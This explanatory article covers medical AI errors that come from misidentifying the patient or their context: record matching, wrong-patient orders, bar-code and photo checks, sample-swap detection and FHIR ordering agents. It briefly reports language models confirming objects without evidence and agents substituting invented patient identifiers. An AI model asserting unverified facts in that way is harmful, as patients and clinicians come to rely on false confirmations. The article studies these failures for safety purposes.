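# How medical AI fails when it does not know who or what its patient is

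## What a medical AI system has to know about its patient

Medical AI systems are computer programs that use information about a patient to produce something a clinic can act on, such as a diagnosis, a reading of an X-ray, a treatment plan or a drug dose. Some run inside hospital software and some inside a pump on the patient's body. Sometimes such a program makes a medical error, such as naming the wrong disease for a set of symptoms. It can also apply correct medical knowledge to wrong assumptions about the patient, and give a dose that would be right if those assumptions were true but harms the actual patient.

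Suppose a drug is dosed at 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The system uses a weight of 70 kilograms and orders 700 milligrams, but the patient is a ten-year-old who weighs 32 kilograms and should get 320. The dosing rule and the multiplication are correct, but the weight is wrong. It may have come from the record of the child's father, who has the same name. The weight field may have been empty, so the software filled in the weight of a standard adult. Or the scale may have shown 70 pounds (about 32 kilograms), and a nurse typed the number in as kilograms.

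So a system has three questions to settle before any medical reasoning starts:

1. Which individual is this? Hospitals answer with patient identifiers, the pieces of data (a name, a birth date, a record number) that tie a person to an electronic health record, the digital file of that person's history, results and orders.
2. What kind of patient is this? The answer covers species, age, size and condition, and it decides whether the patient belongs to the system's intended population, meaning the patients for whom its makers designed and tested it.
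3. Do the data describe this body now? A number can sit in the right record and still be old, in the wrong unit, or the product of a loose sensor.

A safeguard against one of these errors may not prevent another. Software that compares weight with age would catch the pounds error, because 70 kilograms is far outside the usual range for a ten-year-old. It would not flag the father's record, because the weight in that record is normal for the age.

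### MYCIN and the cholera patient

The problem is older than today's AI. MYCIN, an expert system of the 1970s, applied specialists' rules to advise physicians on antibiotics for meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984), a lecture on what such programs lack, uses it as the main example. According to McCarthy, MYCIN prompted the user for the patient's name, sex and age, then for suspected organisms, sites of infection, symptoms and laboratory results. When a rule's pattern matched the facts in the database, the program carried out that rule's action, and the chain of rules ended in a recommended course of antibiotics. Used as intended, MYCIN scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as experts in bacterial disease.

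McCarthy then imagined a user who tells MYCIN that the patient has the cholera bacterium in his intestines. MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the course ended, since cholera kills by draining the body of fluid.

McCarthy's account of the program's vocabulary explains much of this. MYCIN had variables for bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but none for illness, death or patients. It collected facts about a patient but never compared one patient with another, so it would have treated results from the wrong person like any others. It had one crude form of abstention, which is a system's refusal to answer or act, with the case passed to a person. If the user typed the name of a bacterium that was not in its database, it replied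 "unrecognized response". The cholera bacterium was in the database, so the program went ahead, although its designers had not intended it for intestinal infections.

McCarthy considered the obvious reply, that the physician will know the diarrhoea needs treatment and will look elsewhere for how to treat it. In the question period printed with *Common Sense Reasoning*, the last part of the lecture, he said that the physician "is supposed to supply the common sense" and that it was unclear whether MYCIN needed any of its own. This is a fair defence of MYCIN, because its advice went to a trained reader who could see how ill the patient was and who had to write the prescription. The defence fails when no such reader checks the advice before the patient gets the drug. If the program sends the tetracycline order straight to a pump, nobody notices the dehydration or adds the treatment the program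 left out.

A member of the audience said that at least two of the three actors, the program, the physician and the patient, need common sense for the patient to be safe. McCarthy did not respond to this point. By that rule, if there is no physician, the program and the patient must both have common sense, which patients who are unconscious, newborn or not human cannot supply.

McCarthy's second example in the same lecture is about birds, but it also fits the problem of kind. If a customer orders a bird cage and the builder leaves off the top, a judge will side with the customer, because birds fly. If the builder includes a top and the customer refuses to pay full price because the bird is a penguin, the judge will side with the builder, unless the customer had mentioned the penguin. People leave the normal case unsaid and mention only the exceptions that matter, and clinicians talk to each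 other the same way. This works as long as the speaker knows which exceptions matter. A worried parent asking a chatbot about a dose may not know that the child's kidney disease changes it. If the parent doesn't mention the disease and the program therefore assumes an ordinary patient, it will give the wrong dose.

### Contextual error

This kind of mistake is now called a contextual error, an output that looks plausible but ignores a decisive fact about the patient or the situation. The definition follows *Scaling medical AI across clinical contexts* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026). Li, Reis and colleagues named two common causes in *One Patient, Many Contexts* (2025), an earlier version of the same article. A model trained in one hospital, region or population often does worse in another, and many models learn from general medical literature, benchmark questions or narrow tasks, which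 leave out much of what real care involves.

The article is a perspective, meaning that it argues for a view of a field. Li and colleagues measured nothing themselves, so they give no estimate of how often contextual errors happen or how much harm they do. They propose "context-switching", in which a model adjusts its reasoning to the patient and the setting at the moment of use, without retraining. For instance, a model that learned cardiology from adults should adjust when the patient is a child. That may well help when the record correctly shows that the patient is a child, but it cannot help when the model has been given the father's record, because the model would then adjust to the father.

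Researchers first applied the term "contextual error" to doctors. *A qualitative evaluation of the crucial attributes of contextual Information* quotes an older definition, errors that come from "inattention to patient context". Context there mostly meant the patient's money, family, mental state and physical function. One patient made three unnecessary emergency visits because she had missed her dialysis and no one asked her why. *Effect of Electronic Health Record Clinical Decision Support on Contextualization of Care*, a randomised trial, tested prompts in the record that pointed physicians to such facts. The prompts made physicians more likely to address the patient's circumstances in the care plan, but patients' outcomes did not improve overall. Since human clinicians make the same contextual errors as a machine, they cannot be relied on to catch all of the machine's.

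It helps to distinguish these errors from a lack of medical knowledge, as some recent tests do. *LiveMedBench* (2026), a benchmark for medical language models, sorts errors by cause. One category covers failures to use details in the prompt, such as history, vital signs or laboratory results. Another covers knowledge gaps and outdated content. A third covers advice that follows guidelines too rigidly and is correct in theory but wrong for the case.

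### How much medicine the models already know

Lack of medical knowledge is now a much smaller obstacle for AI than it was. The best general-purpose model scored 97.4% on questions from the US medical licensing exam, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, which summarizes a study in *Nature Medicine*. However, patients don't present every relevant fact in one paragraph, as exam questions do.

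Microsoft ran a harder test, published the results in *Science*, and announced them on 22 October 2026 in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Its system, MAI-DxO, has a language model play a panel of doctors: one keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, one picks tests, and one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system diagnosed 83.2% correctly and generalist physicians 36.1%, even though the physicians could consult reference materials. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* gives those figures, along with 80.3% against 46.8% on 325 emergency cases.

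The physicians in the comparison worked alone, but in practice specialists or whole teams would handle cases this hard, so the comparison overstates the gap that would exist in a hospital. Still, the AI system got more than four in five of the cases right. Most of this ability seems to come from the underlying model. GPT-5 reached 78.9% on the hard cases with only a short prompt and no panel, as UA.News reported in *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*.

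*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a preprint that preceded the *Science* paper, describes how the system gets information about each patient. A case opens with two or three sentences. In one example, a 29-year-old woman came to hospital with a sore throat and with swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, and antimicrobial drugs had not helped. The system thus gets the age, sex and main complaint without asking. It has to ask for the rest and name each test exactly ("CBC", a complete blood count, and not "blood work"). A second language model, the Gatekeeper, holds the full case file and reveals only the information requested.

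In one case, the correct diagnosis depended on something that had happened in the patient's last few days, which the system could learn by asking. The patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working without the panel, fixed on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached a wrong diagnosis at an estimated cost of $3,431. The panel version considered poisons within a patient's reach on a ward, asked about hand sanitiser before ordering anything, and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

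The Gatekeeper also has only one file, which is always the right patient's, and the first sentence describes the kind of patient. If the system asks for a result that the file lacks, the Gatekeeper generates one that fits the rest of the case, without marking it as invented. Nori and colleagues had first let it answer "Not Available", but this revealed which lines of inquiry were unproductive. Their fix makes sense for a test of diagnosis, but it means that the system never has to handle a missing result, or one that contradicts the case because it came from someone else's blood. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* describes the same limit in the October study and adds that the protocol scored the diagnosis, not the safety of any treatment.

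Libnanews also mentions a small check in which clinicians reviewed 71 of the emergency records and corrected the listed diagnosis in 13 (18%). This suggests that even curated records can contain wrong diagnoses.

In other tests, the models had less help. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which performance fell when models had to ask follow-up questions, manage incomplete information or revise a decision as details emerged. Those models were older than the best ones in Microsoft's study, so the size of the drop is probably out of date. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) is more recent and examines how models guide a patient through wound care step by step. The models often confirmed objects without evidence ("Yes, that is tape") or told the patient to go on when nothing showed that the last step was complete. Such failures made up roughly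 a third of the errors.

Medical and procedural mistakes were still the largest group of failures in that study, even when the models had the instruction handout, so knowledge still matters in some cases. But the handout could not have prevented the other failures, because it described which step came next, not whether this patient had finished the current one.

### Advice, orders and closed loops

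The harm from a contextual error depends on how the output is used. Some systems, such as MYCIN, give advice that a person may ignore. An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through software tools, such as reading records and placing orders. A pharmacist or nurse may still review its order, but the order looks much like a physician's and comes without the reasons that would accompany a suggestion. In closed-loop dosing, which some insulin pumps use, a device measures the patient, computes a dose and gives it without a person approving each step.

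The most likely failure also depends on the type of system. A chatbot giving advice usually relies on what the user types, so the most likely problem is that the user leaves out a fact about what kind of patient this is. An agent that works across many records can place a correct order in the wrong one. A pump attached to the same body as its sensor has little risk of treating the wrong patient, but it depends almost entirely on the sensor's current reading being accurate. If the reading is false, the pump can repeat the mistake every cycle until something stops it.

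### Measuring a check

Hospitals and manufacturers try to catch these errors with checks, such as an alert when an order does not fit the patient's diagnoses or a filter that rejects an image of the wrong body part. Two numbers describe how well a check works. Sensitivity is the share of errors it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct cases it flags. A stricter setting usually catches more errors but also flags more correct cases.

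Someone looking at a warning wants to know a third thing, which is how likely the warning is to be right. That is the positive predictive value, the share of all warnings that point to a real error. It depends on how common errors are, and the effect is large. Take a check with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and run it on 10,000 orders:

| | 1 order in 1,000 is wrong | 1 order in 10 is wrong |
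|---|---|---|
| Wrong orders | 10 | 1,000 |
| Wrong orders flagged | 9 | 900 |
| Correct orders flagged | about 500 | 450 |
| Positive predictive value | about 2% | about 67% |

The check is the same in both columns. Where errors are rare, a clinician would dismiss more than fifty false warnings for every true one. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09% for half of the warnings to be right when errors are that rare.

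Laboratory studies of a check can mislead for this reason. Researchers often plant errors in a large share of the cases because they would otherwise need a very large sample to see any. If half the test orders are wrong, the same check has a positive predictive value of about 95%, but on a ward with one wrong order in a thousand, that value drops to 2%. Sensitivity and the false-alarm rate carry over to the ward better, provided the planted errors resemble real ones and the study's correct orders resemble ordinary ones.

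A test set with no normal cases cannot yield a false-alarm rate. The 304 journal cases in Microsoft's benchmark include no patients who are healthy or have a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often their system finds a disease in someone who has none.

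## Matching the patient to the record

Hospitals link a person to a record in several steps. A registrar finds the person's existing record or opens a new one. The patient gets a wristband with the record's number, usually as a bar code. A clinician opens the record and places an order in it. At the bedside, a nurse scans the wristband to check that the order is for the person wearing it. A diagnostic or dosing program usually runs after registration and reads whatever record is filed under that number.

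A mistake at any step can cause a wrong-patient error, which is an order, result, note or treatment attached to the wrong person. Mistakes at registration are the hardest to catch, because the later steps mostly check that record numbers match. If the registrar picked the wrong record, the numbers on the wristband, the order and the scan will still match.

Clinicians can make the right decision for the record in front of them and still harm the patient, because the record belongs to someone else. Undark's *Why Is it So Hard to Match Patients With Their Medical Records?* (2019) describes how staff at a hospital in Worcester, Massachusetts, confused the records of two patients with the same name in 2016. Both had come in for a kidney scan on the same day, and one had a healthy kidney removed because of the other's scan. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification*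 (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) cites a team that let a patient in cardiac arrest die without intervention. Someone had opened another patient's record by mistake, and the team followed the do-not-resuscitate order in it. In a survey quoted in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Electronic Health Records* (2016), 20% of hospital chief information officers said that mismatched records had harmed at least one patient at their facility in the past year.

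### Duplicate and merged records

Registration can go wrong by giving one person two records, called duplicates, or by merging two people's records into one. According to Undark, duplicates are much more common, but merged records are more dangerous.

Duplicate records can hide parts of a patient's history. Keely Aarnes, who ran the patient-matching effort at Northwell Health in New York, went back for extra breast scans in 2018 because the radiologist could find none of her earlier ones. The earlier scans would have shown that an abnormality was old and benign. In a 2018 survey, duplicates made up an average of 18% of the records within an organisation. Northwell had a backlog of 220,000 possible duplicates and was adding about 700 a day. One of its executives explained that a registrar who searches for a common name may get 50 results, and will open a new record and leave the sorting for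 later.

Records often get merged when staff assume that a matching name means the same patient. In an example from *Overlaid medical records more dangerous than duplicates*, a registrar searches for "Tabitha Jorgenson", finds one record and assumes it belongs to the woman at the desk, who is in fact a new patient.

A duplicate record can leave an allergy or an earlier result out of what the program reads, and nothing on the page looks odd. A merged record may contain contradictions that software could in principle flag, such as two blood groups or an adult's weight between two readings from a child.

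Name and birth date together identify most people. The same trade article cites a study of a database of more than 85 million people in which first name, last name and birth date were unique for 98.81%, leaving about a million people who shared all three with someone else. By its own count, Harris Health System, the public health system in Houston, had nearly 70,000 instances in 2016 of two or more patients with the same first name, last name and birth date, Undark reports. By 2019 the figure was 138,000, according to Advisory Board's *Harris Health System has 500+ Maria Garcias* (2019).

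The best-known figures from the 2016 count are the 2,488 records with the name Maria Garcia, 231 of which shared a birth date. *Advancing a Nationwide Patient Matching Strategy* (2018) points out that some of these are probably duplicates and raises the question of how many, and which ones. If 2,488 different women had birth dates spread evenly over 25,000 days, or about 68 years, about 236 of them would share a date with another by chance. So if the 231 are records that share a date with at least one other Maria Garcia, nearly all of them could belong to different people, and a registrar who merged them could do a lot of damage. The 2019 count was 528 out of 2,833. Chance would explain only about 300 of those, so that count probably includes more duplicates, although real birth dates are less evenly spread, which makes coincidences more common.

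### Scoring a possible match

Hospitals use software to suggest which records belong to the same patient. The simplest kind follows fixed rules. *Challenges in administrative data linkage for research* describes how England links a person's hospital admissions in three steps, using combinations of the national health number, birth date, sex and postcode. Such rules rarely link two different people's records, but a typing error or an empty field can make them miss a match.

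Probabilistic matching tolerates such errors by adding up evidence. For each field it uses two probabilities, which *Privacy preserving linkage using multiple match-keys* defines as follows:

- m is the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. It is below 1 because people move house and clerks mistype.
- u is the chance that the field agrees when the records belong to different people.

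A pair of records gains log2(m/u) points if the field agrees and log2((1−m)/(1−u)) points, normally a negative number, if it differs. Each point doubles the odds that the two records belong to one person. Agreement on sex is worth only about one point, because the records of two different people agree on it half the time.

Suppose a woman registers at a hospital with a million records. One existing record has her name and birth date but a different address and phone number. With plausible values for m and u, the software would score the pair like this:

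| Field | Comparison | m | u | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full name | agrees | 0.95 | 0.00001 | +16.5 |
| Birth date | agrees | 0.98 | 0.00004 | +14.6 |
| Address | differs | 0.70 | 0.0005 | −1.7 |
| Phone number | differs | 0.60 | 0.0001 | −1.3 |
| Total | | | | about 28 |

Even if she is already in the database, the odds that any given record is hers start at about one in a million. Twenty points bring those odds to even, and the other 8 raise them to more than 250 to 1 in favor of a match. Many systems would join the records at those odds. The differing address and phone number barely count against the match, because people change both.

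Now suppose she is one of 2,500 Maria Garcias in the database, roughly as many as in Harris Health's. The u of 0.00001 was an average over all names. For this name it is 2,500 in a million, or 0.0025, so agreement on the name adds 8.6 points instead of 16.5. The total falls to about 20, which makes the odds that these are the same woman about even. The same four comparisons that justify a merger for a rare name are therefore too weak to justify one for a common name. *Probabilistic record linkage* gives a small example of this correction, in which agreement on "Sayers" counts for about three times as much as agreement on "Smith".

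Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter formalised probabilistic record linkage in 1969. In their scheme, as *(Almost) all of entity resolution* describes it, the software links pairs of records that score above one threshold, rejects pairs that score below another, and marks those in between as possible links, which a hospital can give to a person to check. The thresholds come from the rates of false matches and missed matches that the user will accept. A hospital that worries more about merging different patients' records than about duplicates should set the upper threshold high and accept that staff will have more pairs to review.

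Another weakness of the scoring is that it treats the fields as independent. A father and son may share a full name, address and phone number. With the values in the table, their different birth dates subtract less than 6 points and the matching fields add almost 40, for a total of about 34. The software would merge their records with a higher score than in the first example. This happens because the values of u describe strangers, and relatives' records agree on far more fields. This is one way an adult's weight can end up in a child's record. A hospital could prevent it by requiring review before merging records with birth dates decades apart.

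Better data also helps. In the Maria Garcia example, a matching phone number would raise the total from 20 to about 34 and settle the matter. Northwell checks records against a commercial database covering 350 million people and three decades, so it can often tell that an old address and a new one belong to the same person. Norway gives everyone an 11-digit identity number at birth, but US law in effect bars the federal government from investing in such a number. In 2015, a professional body for health information chiefs offered $1 million for software that could match records with 100% accuracy. It abandoned the contest more than two years later without a winner.

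### Orders in the wrong record

Even with perfect matching, a clinician can open the wrong record and place an order in it. Hospitals used to learn of these errors from voluntary reports, which miss nearly all of them. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Do Electronic Health Records Cause Patient Mixups?*, an interview with the safety researcher Jason Adelman, mentions a study with an average of nine reports per hospital per year. Adelman's automated measure detected more than 5,000 cases in one large medical centre in one year.

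The retract-and-reorder measure searches the record system's logs for orders that a clinician places for one patient, withdraws within 10 minutes, and places for another patient within the next 10 minutes. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, checked 223 such events and confirmed 170 as wrong-patient orders, a positive predictive value of 76.2%. They estimated that clinicians at four hospitals placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009, or about 14 a day.

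*A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a whole health system, whose clinicians placed 21.4 million orders in 2018. Of these, 11,537 fitted the wrong-patient pattern, or about 54 per 100,000. Some of these matches are false positives, such as when a doctor cancels an accidental duplicate and then happens to order the same test for the next patient.

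The measure also counts only errors that the clinician caught. It misses orders that reached the wrong patient, orders that a supervisor or pharmacist cancelled, mistakes that the clinician noticed after 15 minutes, and orders that nobody placed again for the right patient. Spector and colleagues defend the use of near misses by arguing that they are up to 100 times as frequent as errors that reach patients and arise in the same way. That is reasonable for comparing safeguards, but the count depends on how often clinicians notice their mistakes as well as how often they make them, so a ward where people are too busy to notice could look safer than it is. The search also leaves out orders that computers generate, so it would need changes to measure errors by AI agents.

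Because the search can run every half hour, researchers can phone while the clinician still remembers the event. In the interviews, interruptions explained 80.6% of the errors. Typically, a doctor working in one patient's record is asked about another patient, opens the second record to answer, and then carries on entering the first patient's orders there. Clicking the neighbouring name in a patient list, the cause given in earlier accounts based on focus groups and surveys, explained only 10.6%.

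Newborns are especially vulnerable to mix-ups because hospitals typically register them under the mother's name. In one case from Weatherford and colleagues, a clinician mistook the record of a baby listed as the male child of Jane Doe for his mother's, and ordered psychiatric drugs for him. Since 2019 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, has required a distinct method of identifying newborns. Mothers are also easy to mistake for each other, since they are all women of similar age in hospital for the same reason. In *Wrong-Patient Orders in Obstetrics*, Kern-Goldberger, Kneifati-Hayek and colleagues (2021) found 79.5 retract-and-reorder events per 100,000 order sessions for mothers on obstetric units, compared with 42.3 for women of similar age on general wards. An order session is a run of orders by one clinician for one patient.

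### Alerts, open records and photographs

Adelman and colleagues used their measure in a randomised trial with 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 order sessions. One group saw an alert prompting them to verify the patient's identity, another had to re-enter identifying details before ordering, and a third ordered as usual. The alert reduced the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16% (95% confidence interval 2% to 28%), and re-entry reduced them by 40% (29% to 50%).

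Re-entry probably works better because people have to look at a patient's details to type them in, but can dismiss an alert without reading it. However, re-entry interrupts every session to prevent a rare error. At a rate of about 90 wrong-patient sessions per 100,000, clinicians confirm the right patient about 1,100 times for each time they have the wrong one. Re-entry also fails to prevent more than half of the errors.

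Letting clinicians open only one record at a time did not significantly reduce wrong-patient sessions in *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records* (Adelman, Applebaum and colleagues, 2019), which covered 3,356 clinicians and 12.1 million orders. Clinicians limited to one record had 90.7 wrong-patient sessions per 100,000, and those who could open up to four had 88.0 (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.20). The difference was also not significant in emergency, inpatient or outpatient care taken separately. The limit had seemed sensible because interruptions make people switch records, and US guidance recommended it in 2016 based on expert opinion.

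Clinicians allowed to open four records still had only one open in 66.2% of their sessions, which weakened the comparison. But the confidence interval rules out a large benefit from the restriction, and it had drawbacks, as clinicians elsewhere reported getting around it by using a colleague's login or giving orders verbally. Weatherford and colleagues dropped the recommendation from the revised guidance. In the trial, inpatient clinicians had about 185 wrong-patient sessions per 100,000, compared with about 8 for outpatient clinicians.

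Photographs have worked better, without interrupting anyone. Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, studied 2.6 million orders in a Boston emergency department that had begun photographing patients at registration. There were 133 retract-and-reorder events per 100,000 orders when a photograph appeared at the top of the screen, compared with 186 when none did. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the odds of such an event were 43% lower with a photograph.

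This study was not randomised, and staff were less likely to photograph the sickest patients. That selection probably did not create the effect, because the sickest patients had fewer wrong-patient orders than others, so leaving them out of the photographed group would make photographs look less useful than they are. Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found 40% lower odds of these events for patients with photographs in a children's hospital system.

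A randomised trial has since supported these results. It compared no photograph with a photograph in the screen's banner, in a pop-up that the clinician had to click, or in both. All three displays significantly reduced wrong-patient orders, according to AHRQ's *Displaying Patient Photos in Medical Records Reduces Errors, Improves Patient Safety*, which gives no figure for the reduction. The banner worked about as well as the pop-up, so Adelman, who led the trial, recommends the banner alone. Only about 40% of patients had a photograph when the trial began, and a hospital that wants the benefit has to collect the missing photographs. The Boston department spent less than $1,600 on cameras and accessories.

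Photographs do little to help identify newborns, who look too much alike. PlainTrial's *Pictographs for Preventing Wrong-Patient Errors in NICUs* describes a trial that gives each baby in intensive care a picture symbol instead. Photographs also don't help software that retrieves a record by its number without checking the patient's face.

### Two identifiers and the bedside scan

Staff are supposed to check at least two patient identifiers before giving a drug or starting a procedure. Spain's health ministry called for this again in October 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *Sanidad exige dos identificadores para evitar errores de medicación en los hospitales* (2026). Under Harris Health's safety alert *Verifying Patient Identification* (2021), staff ask patients to state their full name and birth date. They must never read the details out for the patient to confirm, presumably because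 a drowsy, deaf or frightened patient may confirm details that are wrong. If two patients share a name and birth date, staff also check the record number, the address or another personal detail.

The alert describes a procedure on the wrong patient. The clinicians had relied on the name card on the door, which had someone else's name on it. No one asked the patient, who could have corrected the mistake.

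Some patients cannot answer questions about who they are or have no documents for staff to check. In early 2026, staff at a public hospital in Hong Kong could not verify the medical history of a patient without identity documents and prescribed an anticoagulant in error, according to The Standard's *Public hospitals record 26 serious medication errors in first quarter* (2026).

With bar codes, the nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug, and the software warns if either doesn't match the order. *Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings* cites four systematic reviews, which suggest that scanning may reduce errors of patient, drug, dose and route. The results vary considerably between studies, so the effect may depend on how a hospital sets up and uses the system. For blood samples, Weatherford and colleagues cite an analysis in which facilities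 with electronic identification had less than a third as many tubes with the wrong person's blood as facilities that checked by hand.

Scanning also makes it more likely that someone checks the patient's identity at all. In *An Evaluation of the Impact of Barcode Patient and Medication Scanning*, Barakat and Franklin (2020) observed nurses' drug rounds on two similar surgical wards in a UK hospital. Nurses checked the identity of 74% of patients on the ward without scanners and a higher percentage on the ward with them.

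A scan checks that a bar code matches an order, so it can confirm who the patient is only if the patient is wearing the right armband. In another case from the Harris Health alert, a nurse's scan set off a warning because the patient was wearing the armband of someone else on the unit. Staff had put the wrong sheet of labels and armbands in the patient's chart. The scan caught the mistake because the order was in the right record. If the doctor had also been working from the other patient's record, the armband would have matched the order and there would have been no warning.

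Nurses can defeat the check by scanning a spare copy of the wristband away from the bedside. The software then records that the patient was identified, even though nobody has looked at the patient. Such workarounds often have practical causes. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, found that staff had to replace wristbands on admission because different parts of the hospital used different identification systems, and that the printers often failed. Other people borrowed the laptops used for scanning, and spilled liquid medicine made bar codes unreadable. If a hospital punishes workarounds without fixing the printers, staff will probably just hide the workarounds better. Under the revised US guidance, hospitals should test the scanning process for such problems and monitor its use after rollout.

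### Biometric identification

Scanning a fingerprint, a face or the veins in a palm avoids the problem of the copied wristband, because the patient has to be present. Weatherford and colleagues added biometrics to the latest revision of the guidance, for use at registration and before selected steps in care. A medication cart, for example, can stay locked until it has scanned the patient's palm. They rate the evidence for biometrics as medium, a grade that covers common sense, expert opinion and reports of harm where a practice was absent. They gave photographs and bar codes the higher grade, which requires studies that show an improvement.

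Harris Health has scanned patients' palm veins since 2011, partly because many of its patients share the name Maria Garcia. The scan can also identify a patient who is too badly injured to speak, if the patient has registered before. At Atrium Health in North Carolina, 4% to 5% of patients decline the scan, according to Advisory Board, so the hospital needs another way to identify them. Privacy laws restrict biometrics in some places, and face recognition may be less accurate for Black patients, who would then bear more of the errors or delays.

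A biometric scan can also repeat an old mistake. If a registrar links a patient's palm to the wrong record on the first visit, every later scan will open that record. The scan generally works only within one health system, so a hospital outside that system has to identify the patient by name and birth date.

### Blood samples and scans under the wrong name

A test result in a patient's record can come from someone else if a nurse mislabels a tube or a technician files an image under the wrong name. Comparing the result with the patient's earlier ones can reveal the mistake. Laboratories have long used delta checks, which flag a result that differs too much from the patient's last one. A single test is weak evidence of whose sample it is, because many people have similar values and one person's values change with illness.

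Software can compare many tests at once. *Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control (PBRTQC)* describes a study in which Rosenbaum and Baron took patients who had the same 11 blood tests twice within 36 hours and simulated errors by swapping some of the later samples between patients. According to *Clinlabomics*, their best model had an area under the curve of 0.97 and did considerably better than single-test delta checks. The area under the curve is the chance that the model rates a random swapped sample as more suspicious than a random correct one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

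Swaps are harder to detect with fewer tests and a longer gap between samples. In another study in the same review, a model looked for swaps using only two measures of blood sugar, in samples from eight months into a diabetes trial. The model scored 0.79, and the best laboratory expert scored 0.73. The study put errors in half of the samples, far more than a real laboratory would see.

Research continues with larger datasets and more routine tests. In *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors*, Sürmeli, Staritzbichler and colleagues (2025) started with 799,721 samples from a German hospital and examined which components of the complete blood count, one of the most common tests, do most to reveal a swap. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review from October 2026, lists the detection of mislabelled blood among recent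 uses of AI in the laboratory.

Images carry even more of a person's identity. In *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature*, Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022) trained a model to tell whether two chest X-rays show the same person. It was right 95.55% of the time, with an area under the curve of 0.994. They meant this as a privacy warning, since it shows that removing the name from an X-ray does not make it anonymous. *Patient Identification Based on Deep Metric Learning for Preventing Human Errors* applied the same idea to safety, testing a check for misfiled chest X-rays on images from two clinical collections. *Patient Re-Identification Based on Deep Metric Learning in Trunk Computed Tomography Images* extended it to CT scans from different manufacturers' machines.

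But misfiled images are rare. The CT study cites an average rate of 0.075% for X-rays at one hospital, and another study's estimate of 0.002% for near misses. Suppose a check is right 95.55% of the time for both misfiled and correctly filed images, and a hospital runs it on 100,000 images, 75 of them misfiled. It would flag about 72 of the misfiled images and about 4,450 correctly filed ones. Radiologists would see more than 60 false warnings for each true one and would soon stop reading them. Because the area under the curve is as high as 0.994, raising the threshold for warnings could remove many of the false ones, but a hospital would have to find the right threshold using its own images.

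Such comparisons cannot catch or prevent every error. In the UK, the radiation error that hospitals most often reported to the regulator in 2021–2022 was examining the wrong patient. By the time software can compare the images, the patient has already received the radiation. A patient's first sample or scan has no earlier one to be compared with. And if the record already contains two people's results, the check may flag a correctly labelled sample.

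## AI agents that place orders in patient records

An AI agent reads a patient's record and places orders by sending short text requests to the record system. Most of these requests follow FHIR, a standard that the major record vendors support. A GET request reads data and a POST request writes data.

Several studies of such agents use a simulated record system that Jiang, Black and colleagues (2025), in *MedAgentBench*, built from the data of 100 de-identified patients. It comes with 300 tasks based on everyday requests from physicians. In one kind of task, the agent checks a patient's potassium and orders a supplement if the level is too low. If the latest result is 3.1, the work goes like this:

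1. The agent receives the instruction, the patient's record number and a dosing rule: 10 milliequivalents (mEq) of potassium for every 0.1 that the level is below 3.5.
2. It sends a GET request for the potassium results under that record number.
3. The server replies with the results.
4. The agent calculates a dose of 40 mEq and sends a POST request with the patient's number, the drug code and the dose.
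5. It reports that it has finished.

The patient's number appears in steps 2 and 4, and the agent can get it wrong in either. If it uses another patient's number in both, it will follow the dosing rule correctly for the wrong person, and the intended patient will get nothing. If the number is wrong only in step 2, the intended patient will get a dose based on someone else's blood. That order will pass the nurse's bar-code scan at the bedside because it has a valid drug code, an ordinary dose and the right patient's number. If the patient's own potassium is already high, the extra 40 mEq could cause a dangerous heart rhythm.

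Agents can get a patient's number wrong because many record systems give each patient an internal number as well as the record number that staff use. The agent has to look up the internal number before it requests anything else. *GRASP* (2026), a method that improves agents by writing instructions for them, includes an instruction against two mistakes at this step. Some agents send the next request before the lookup has finished. Others replace the internal number with something else, such as the record number without its first letter or the word "UNKNOWN".

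A request with the wrong patient number often matches no patient and fails harmlessly, but this becomes less likely as more of the possible numbers are in use. The 100 patients in MedAgentBench have random seven-digit numbers, so a random error would match another patient about once in 100,000 times. In a hospital with a million patients and seven-digit numbers, it would do so about once in ten times. MedAgentBench's small size therefore makes these errors look safer than they are. Hospitals can reduce the risk by adding a check digit, which is calculated from the other digits and makes any number with a single wrong digit invalid.

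MedAgentBench also never carries out the orders. It checks the format of each POST request and returns a success message. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that agents still received this message when they sent orders to an address where a real server would have rejected them. The best model completed about 70% of the benchmark's tasks in early 2025, and GPT-4.1 later reached 91% with better tools and instructions.

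### Agents that copy data from the wrong patient

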